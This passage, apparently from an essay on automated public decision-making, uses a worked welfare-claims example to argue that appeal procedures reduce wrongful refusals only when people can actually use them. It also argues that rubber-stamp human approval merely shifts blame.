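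Procedures for correcting errors can also reduce the number of wrong final decisions without changing the system's measured accuracy. Suppose a program that assesses welfare claims wrongly refuses 30 out of 1,000. If 20 of those 30 people appeal and 18 win, only 12 are left without money they should have had. The institution also learns which kinds of claim the program gets wrong, provided that somebody records why the appeals succeeded.

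These purposes don't justify every procedure introduced to serve them. A clerk who has to approve 400 refusals a day can't give any of them much thought, and naming her as the person responsible would shift blame in the way Green described. An agency can test an appeals process as it would test a model, by checking how many wrongly refused people appeal, how long they wait and how many win. If only 2 of the 30 appeal because the form is hard to find, the right of appeal protects very few people, even if both win.
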